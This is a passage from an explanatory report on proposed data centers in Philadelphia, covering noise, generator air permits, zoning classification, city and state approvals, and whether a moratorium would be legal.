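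A data center could meet ordinary noise limits and still keep people awake with a low hum. Most limits use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-frequency sounds, even though these sounds travel farther and pass through walls more easily. Prince William County, Virginia, moved toward limits that account for low frequencies after residents near an Amazon data center recorded persistent tones.

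New fans at that Amazon site cut the noise by about 10 decibels, which most people hear as roughly half as loud. Residents estimated the cost at $30 million. Bray and Dominici suggest that cooling design affects noise more than anything else. They estimate that designs with few or no large fans are 15 to 30 decibels quieter than the noisiest equipment, based on equipment ratings rather than comparisons of finished data centers. Dry cooling saves water but could make a building louder, since it generally has to move more air than a cooling tower does.

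### Backup generators and air permits

Data centers keep backup generators because even a brief power failure can interrupt work for thousands of customers. Batteries take over at once, and diesel generators start soon afterwards. A data center at the Bellwether District would need the generators most in its first years, when it would depend on PECO's temporary line. Backing up all 500 MW would take about 170 to 200 generators of 2.5 to 3 MW each.

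Diesel generators emit soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. These generators run mostly for tests, but regulators count all the emissions possible in the hours a permit allows. According to Virginia DEQ (2025), the environmental agency in the state with the most data centers, NOx emissions usually determine whether a new facility needs a minor permit or a much stricter major one.

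The usual federal threshold for a major source is 100 tons of NOx a year, which ten or more backup engines can easily exceed, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. Pennsylvania has long used a threshold of 25 tons for Philadelphia and its suburbs because of their smog. Owners take care to stay below 25 tons. For example, Philadelphia Air Management Services (2023) put the potential emissions of one transit agency site with two small heat and power units at 24.71 tons.

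A 500 MW data center would have trouble doing the same. Large emergency diesels without extra controls emit about 6 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, while those that meet the strictest federal standard emit no more than 0.67 grams. If a permit allowed all the engines to run at full power for 100 hours a year, engines without extra controls could emit about 330 tons and the cleaner ones about 37. A limit of about 65 hours would keep the cleaner engines below 25 tons. Staying below 25 tons would be much easier for the customer's first 140 MW, since the cleaner engines would emit about 10 tons in 100 hours.

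Air Management Services (AMS), the city's air pollution agency, would have to approve the backup generators before they were installed. Its installation permit covers emergency generators and lasts until AMS tests the equipment and issues a license (Philadelphia Air Management Services, 2019). Under the newer form, every installation must also pass a risk assessment for hazardous pollutants or qualify for an exemption (Philadelphia Air Management Services, 2025). An owner can propose a limit on running hours. Applications are public, except for details AMS agrees to keep confidential, so an application for dozens of large engines would be a strong sign that a data center was coming.

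Philadelphia has also regulated emergency generators separately since 2009, under the Philadelphia Air Pollution Control Board's *Control of Emissions from Emergency Generators and Fire Pumps*. Operating limits are stricter from May to September, when sunlight turns NOx into smog (Fried-Petersen, *Emergency Generator Compliance in Philadelphia (May to September)*, 2025). A data center owner would have to schedule generator tests around those limits.

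Perrin reported Marilyn Howarth's view that the city's air rules would be a significant obstacle to any data center. Her view is well founded for a 500 MW data center with ordinary diesel engines, but probably does not apply to all data centers, since smaller ones already operate in the city and cleaner engines would cost little compared with the servers. If a data center took its power from PECO, the rules would most likely determine which engines the owner bought and how long it could run them. They would be a much bigger obstacle to a data center that generated its own power.

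### Gas turbines on site

Some developers install gas turbines because they can get them running sooner than a utility can build new lines. SpaceXAI did this for Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis powered by a gas plant just across the state line in Mississippi. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to estimate that the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms of NOx an hour after February 2026, about 19 times what they expected from its permit.

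The permit was for 41 permanent turbines with catalytic controls that remove most of the NOx. Construction fell behind, so the company kept running temporary turbines, and only 14 of its 69 units had those controls in late July. Sassaman's phrase "terrible amount of pollution from natural gas" fairly describes this plant but would not describe a Philadelphia data center that used grid power, although power plants elsewhere would burn more gas to supply it.

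At the Mississippi plant's rate, 500 MW of turbines without controls would emit about 4,500 tons of NOx a year if they ran all the time. Controls would greatly reduce this, but the permit for the 41 permanent turbines allows about 400 tons a year. A plant a quarter of that size would emit about 100 tons, four times Philadelphia's 25-ton limit for a minor source. Its owner would probably need to get a major permit, install the best available controls and offset the plant's emissions with cuts at other polluters.

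HRP said it had no plans for a "traditional power plant", which makes a large gas plant at the Bellwether District less likely, but a tenant might still want turbines for a few years. If a tenant needed 500 MW and received only 140 MW in 2029, it might want to generate some of the other 360 MW itself.

Nobody has made a similar statement about Grant Avenue. With no known request for grid power there, a developer in a hurry would have even more reason to consider gas. A developer that chose gas would have to satisfy the FAA that hot exhaust rising beside a runway was safe for aircraft.

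## Zoning and city approvals

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have applied to the city for a data center at either site. The known projects at the Bellwether District are HRP's warehouses, DrinkPAK's cannery and TerraPower's isotope plant. There is no known application for any kind of building at 2600 Grant Avenue. The request for 500 MW went to PECO, a private company, so it does not appear in the city's permit records.

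A search of the city's permit records for "data center" could miss an application for one, even after the Department of Licenses and Inspections (L&I) had approved it. L&I issues the city's zoning and building permits and describes each use in the zoning code's terms. A hair salon, for example, gets a permit for "personal services," according to the City of Philadelphia's *Use Classification Guide* (2024). The code has no category for data centers, so a permit for one might mention only an industrial use.

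The state also has a public map of proposed data centers, but it covers only projects whose developers have contacted DEP, the state's environmental agency. Pennsylvania knows of at least 100 proposals, but the vast majority of their developers have not formally approached the state about permits, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Tell us about a Data Center Proposal in your Community*. A Philadelphia project could therefore be well advanced before it appeared on the map.

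### The missing category

Philadelphia's zoning code divides the city into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Some uses are allowed by right, meaning without a variance, special approval or vote. Others need a special exception from the Zoning Board of Adjustment. In the industrial districts, *The Philadelphia Code* prohibits any use that isn't on the list.

The Bellwether District is zoned I-3, which the City of Philadelphia calls "Heavy Industrial." The old code labeled this class LR, for "least restricted." The class is meant for businesses with a large impact on their surroundings, and the Department of Licenses and Inspections gives oil refining, smelting and animal slaughter as examples of the most intensive industries. A data center's noise or emissions would not necessarily make it unsuitable for this zoning.

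It is harder to say which listed use a data center would be. L&I describes industrial uses as producing goods from materials and warehouses as buildings that store goods, and a data center doesn't quite fit either description. L&I tells its staff to refuse a few uses, such as landfills and RV parks, because the code doesn't define them. Data centers aren't on its list of uses it has already classified, so L&I could refuse one outright.

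L&I would probably place a data center in an existing use category. One of the city's smaller data centers already has the same zoning as the Bellwether District. The best fit may be "general industrial," which includes industrial uses whose noise or other effects regularly reach beyond the property line. At 2600 Grant Avenue, whether a data center is allowed could depend on the class of industrial zoning. If the land is zoned I-1, for light industry, like the warehouse at 2501 Grant Avenue, a data center with loud cooling fans might not qualify.

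The new category that the planners suggested would settle this, but it wouldn't necessarily make data centers harder to build. The City Council could require a special exception for every hyperscale data center, which would guarantee a hearing. It could instead allow them by right in I-3, which would give a developer at the Bellwether District more certainty than today.

### The approvals a developer would need

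Zoning is usually the first step, according to the City of Philadelphia's guidance for developers, and every new use of land needs a zoning permit. The developer then needs approvals from several other agencies. The city's *Development Checklist* (2024) covers most of these approvals.

| Approval | Who decides | Public hearing or vote |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning permit | L&I | None if the use is by right |
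| Civic Design Review | An advisory committee | Public meeting, but many industrial buildings are exempt |
| Variance or special exception, if needed | Zoning Board of Adjustment | Hearing and board vote |
| Stormwater plan | Philadelphia Water Department | None |
| Earth disturbance permit | DEP | Public comment possible, no vote |
| Air permits for generators | Air Management Services | Hearing possible for a major source |
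| Building and electrical permits | L&I | None |
| Power connection | PECO | None by the city, though temporary lines may need state approval |
| Sale or lease of city land (Grant Avenue only) | City Council | Hearing and Council vote |

Civic Design Review is the step most likely to bring a large private building before the public. It normally applies to projects with more than 100,000 square feet of new floor area, or more than 50,000 if they affect residential property, according to the City of Philadelphia's *Civic Design Review*. The developer must first notify and meet with neighbors. A committee that includes architects, a sustainability professional and neighborhood representatives then discusses the design at a public meeting.

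A data center at the Bellwether District could avoid this review. The code exempts buildings in I-3 whose main use is industrial, wholesale or storage, as long as they don't affect residential property. A residential property counts as affected only if it is very close, such as when it shares a side or rear lot line with the project or is within 200 feet on the same side of the block. A building in the middle of the southern campus would almost certainly be too far from any home. In the north, near Grays Ferry, HRP might be able to avoid the review by drawing the data center's lot so that it touches no residential land.

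If L&I classified a data center as industrial, the developer could get a zoning permit with no public meeting. A large data center classified as an office or utility use would need the review and might not be allowed in I-3.

The review could delay a data center but not stop it. L&I has to wait for the committee before approving the project, but the review counts as finished after 150 days if the developer has taken part in good faith. L&I can then ignore the recommendations. The committee's criteria include walkability, daylight, open space and environmentally sustainable design, but not the effect on electricity bills.

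The later permits depend on technical standards. The Water Department reviews stormwater plans for projects that disturb more than about 15,000 square feet of ground, and 40 acres is more than 100 times that. At the refinery, the department's engineers would have to make sure rainwater didn't soak into polluted soil and spread the contamination. DEP reviews only individual activities, such as moving earth or discharging wastewater, and it cannot refuse a project because the public opposes it, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development* (2026).

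Neighbors could still force a hearing by appealing L&I's zoning permit to the Zoning Board, generally within 30 days. Because the zoning code has no category for data centers, they could plausibly argue that L&I had misclassified the project. But they would have to notice the permit in time, and its wording might not help them.

### Could a developer break ground today?

Before breaking ground, a developer starting from nothing would need at least a zoning permit, an approved stormwater plan and a state permit to move earth. Getting those would probably take several months. At Grant Avenue, the developer would also need the Council's permission to use the land. Hannah Sassaman's statement to reporters at the September rally, "A developer could break ground today," is therefore wrong if taken literally.

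The claim is closer to true at the Bellwether District, for two reasons. First, HRP has been moving soil there for years, so it could prepare ground for its planned warehouses and later offer it to a data center company. Second, HRP has two finished warehouses with no announced tenant. A zoning permit covers any business in the same category unless L&I has attached a condition, so if L&I decided that a data center was a kind of warehouse, one could move into either building without a new zoning permit. It would still need building, electrical and air permits.

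This is an unlikely route to a hyperscale data center because L&I defines a warehouse as a place to store goods, and a developer spending billions of dollars on servers would probably want a building designed for them. Residents could ask L&I now, before it issues any permit, how it would classify a data center.

According to 6abc Philadelphia, Sassaman also said in the same interview that residents who could be affected by a data center lack a meaningful process, a claim that is better supported. At the Bellwether District, a developer could plausibly get every city approval without a public hearing or a vote by any elected official. The approvals might take a year or more instead of a day, but residents would have little formal say at any point.

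### How the city has responded

The City Council has discussed data centers since 2025 without passing any rules for them. Councilmember Isaiah Thomas held hearings late that year on rising energy costs and named data centers as one of the causes. Councilmember Rue Landau later won approval for a resolution calling for hearings on data centers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, those hearings hadn't taken place by mid-July 2026, and the Council had passed only the two members' nonbinding resolutions on the subject. There had also been talk of a moratorium earlier in the year.

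On September 14, the day of the rally, Council President Kenyatta Johnson's office said that no legislation or resolution "concerning this issue" had been introduced. That seems to contradict the newspaper, but Johnson's staff were probably referring to a moratorium. The office also said that Council members and the Parker administration were still discussing data centers. Johnson's position is especially important because his council district includes the refinery land, and the Council usually follows the local member on zoning.

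Mayor Cherelle Parker set up her task force two days later through Executive Order 2026-06, with 10 members and a deadline of June 30, 2027. Officials from the Office of Sustainability and the Office of Clean and Green co-lead it, and at least eight other city departments have a representative, according to PhillyVoice. That appears to leave no seat for a resident, although the members must consult experts and community groups. They will also look at decommissioning, or what happens to a data center when it closes. This is relevant to the Bellwether District, where HRP has already had to clear one abandoned industrial complex.

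Parker said the city needed to understand the facts and identify safeguards "before Philadelphia considers any major data center proposal," but the task force can't make developers wait. If a developer applied for a by-right permit in January, L&I would have to process the application under the current code. Even if design review took the full 150 days, the developer could have a zoning permit before the task force reported.

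Opponents made much the same objection. Alex Bomstein, the executive director of the Clean Air Council, told WHYY that without a moratorium, "we will be waiting while the development will be happening." Commenters on Parker's Instagram post called the task force out of touch and asked for an outright ban. Bomstein expected no regulations to be introduced until fall 2027. That is realistic because the report is due around the start of the Council's summer break, and a zoning bill then needs a Planning Commission review and a public hearing. The city elects a mayor and Council that November, so the next Council could write the rules.

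The campaign continued in late October, when protesters in costume handed out flyers at City Hall while the coalition lobbied Council members, DuChene reported. The Council had still not passed a moratorium, and nobody seems to have introduced a bill for one by early December. The task force hasn't published any findings.

### The governor's order

Governor Josh Shapiro's order of August 18 gives the state more influence over data centers that need more than 25 MW. The Philadelphia customer's first 140 MW would be well above that. A developer can sign a legally binding agreement with DEP to meet the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Requirements. These include paying the full cost of the data center's electricity supply, using local workers, saving water and making a community benefits agreement.

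Signing is optional, but it makes the state's review faster. DEP will consider a signer's applications as they arrive. If a developer doesn't sign, DEP won't begin its review until the project has all its local zoning approvals and any water permits it needs. DEP also won't issue any permit until it has reviewed every application, and the developer loses the benefit of two state programs that set deadlines for permit decisions.

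Even a developer who signs can't get a state permit until the project has local approvals, so a city moratorium that blocked the zoning permit would also hold up DEP's permits. The developer must also show that the data center is consistent with the local comprehensive plan, which an ordinary by-right zoning permit doesn't require. The Planning Commission might therefore gain some influence if DEP asked it whether a data center fits the plan for the refinery land.

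The order probably has less force in Philadelphia than in the suburbs, because the city's Air Management Services handles air permits and the order directs only state agencies. It also covers only permit applications filed after August 18, so it would not affect any state permits that HRP already had for the wider site. Related infrastructure that isn't itself a data center is exempt, according to September slides from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office. This exemption would most likely cover PECO's Bellwether substation.

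Taxes could be a stronger reason to sign than faster permits. Pennsylvania exempts qualifying data center equipment from sales tax, but new applicants for the exemption now have to meet the GRID Requirements. At the state rate of 6%, the exemption would save $600 million on $10 billion of servers, and a 500 MW data center could easily need that many. A developer at the Bellwether District might be able to avoid this condition, because the site's Keystone Opportunity Zone benefits can include sales tax relief and the order doesn't mention that program. To be sure of closing this gap, the governor would have to apply the same standards to the zones.

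The standards don't seem to have attracted many developers so far. *Shapiro's pivot* (Malone, 2026) reports that none of the data center projects the state had previously expedited had signed on by late October. But only ten weeks had passed, and some developers may have been waiting to see the final terms.

The order also bars state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements for data centers, so residents might learn of a project sooner once its developer approaches the state. HRP, PECO and city agencies can still keep talks confidential, so the ban doesn't help residents learn of a project before then.

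### Bellwether's place in the fast-track program

Pennsylvania included the Bellwether District in its Permit Fast Track Program, which the state created in 2024 to coordinate and speed up permits for large projects. Malone reported that more than half of the program's projects were data centers. People who saw Bellwether on the list could reasonably have wondered whether it was one too.

As of June 2025, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's listing described the project as a logistics campus and an innovation campus, and did not mention a data center. This is decent evidence that HRP wasn't asking the state to expedite one at the time, but PECO didn't present the request for power until five months later.

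Shapiro's order removed all data center projects from the program, and his office reported in September that the removal was complete. The Bellwether District was not listed as a data center project, so it probably remains in the program for its warehouses and laboratories. A data center there could no longer use the program, but HRP could still get faster permits for shared roads or drainage that a data center would later use, unless the state treated those as part of the data center.

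Losing access to the program would delay a data center but wouldn't subject it to tougher rules. Even before the order, projects in the program needed the same permits and had to meet the same standards as other projects, according to PA Environment Daily's *DEP Considering Permits For 17 A.I. Data Center Projects* (2026).

### What a three-year moratorium would do

A moratorium would have to define a data center, because the zoning code doesn't. Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) reported that Baltimore's council voted in May for a one-year pause on data centers of 10 MW or more, along with a nine-month study. A 10 MW threshold in Philadelphia would cover both phases of the PECO customer's project but exempt smaller data centers. The campaign has asked for a pause on all data centers.

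The Council would also have to decide which step of the development process to ban. If it banned only construction, a developer could get permits during the three years and start building as soon as the ban ended. A ban on accepting or approving applications would prevent that, and the developer would then have to follow any rules the city had written in the meantime.

At the Bellwether District, a moratorium that took effect in spring 2027 would end in spring 2030. If construction then took 18 months to two years, the first phase would open in late 2031 or early 2032 instead of around the end of 2029. PECO's customer could also build somewhere else, which many of the campaign's supporters would consider a success.

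During a moratorium on data centers, HRP could keep building warehouses, and PECO could probably keep working on the substation, since the moratorium wouldn't cover electrical equipment. But if PECO went ahead with expensive equipment for a data center that might not be allowed, its other customers could face a larger risk. A careful utility would wait or ask for more collateral.

The city owns the Grant Avenue site, so it can already refuse a data center there. A moratorium would mainly make it harder for city officials to change their minds before 2030.

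### Does Philadelphia have the power to pass one?

Philadelphia probably has the power to pass a moratorium, but it would be taking some legal risk. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down a township's one-year pause on new residential development. The court held that the Municipalities Planning Code, the state law under which most municipalities regulate land use, gave them the power to regulate development but not the separate power to suspend it.

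The City Council has final say over changes to the zoning code after the Planning Commission reviews them, according to the City of Philadelphia. The Municipalities Planning Code doesn't apply to Philadelphia, which has its own home rule charter and broad authority over local matters, so the city could argue that *Naylor* doesn't apply to it. HRP could answer that the court's reasoning still applies, and that the city needs clear permission from the state to suspend a lawful use. No Pennsylvania court appears to have decided this question for a data center moratorium in Philadelphia.

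The city's argument would be stronger if the moratorium were short and tied to a study. In 2002, the US Supreme Court ruled that development pauses totaling 32 months around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to compensate every owner. The court also suggested that a pause of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Three years is slightly longer than the Tahoe pauses, and the mayor's task force is supposed to finish in less than ten months, so the city would have to explain why it needed the extra time. But HRP could still lease its land to other businesses, which would make it hard to show that a pause on one use had taken the property's value.

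A permanent ban, like the one in the campaign's petition, would be riskier because Pennsylvania courts are generally hostile to zoning that excludes a legitimate business from an entire municipality.

The Council could avoid much of this risk by changing the zoning instead. For example, it could create the category that the planners suggested and require a special exception for any hyperscale data center. Developers could then apply, but each project would need a public hearing. The city has much clearer authority to do this, although opponents would not get a complete halt.

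### Would an application filed first escape?

An application filed before the Council took up a moratorium would probably be exempt from it. Under Pennsylvania courts' pending ordinance doctrine, a municipality can refuse a permit that conflicts with a proposed zoning change only if the change was already publicly under consideration when the developer applied. Landau's resolution calling for hearings probably wouldn't count, because it didn't propose a specific change to the code.

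The request to PECO almost certainly wouldn't protect the Philadelphia customer, because it isn't an application to use land. For protection, the customer or HRP would have to file an application with L&I. They could do that fairly quickly if they had a site plan, so a long public debate before anyone introduced a bill might encourage them to apply. The Council could reduce this risk by introducing the bill and advertising a hearing as early as possible.

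The Council could also exempt a project already under way from a moratorium. When Tulsa paused new data centers, its council exempted the first two phases of Project Anthem, the county's only major data center project in progress, according to Morgan's *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*. Philadelphia has no known application, so a moratorium passed now wouldn't need such an exemption.

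Filing first doesn't guarantee approval, as Upper Merion's rejection of Brian O'Neill's plan shows. O'Neill withdrew a related zoning appeal on October 19, but his attorney, Marc Kaplin, said he was continuing with lawsuits to force the township to approve the plan (DuChene, 2026, *Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?*). Philadelphia could face a similar lawsuit if a developer applied under the current code and the city refused a data center that the code allowed.
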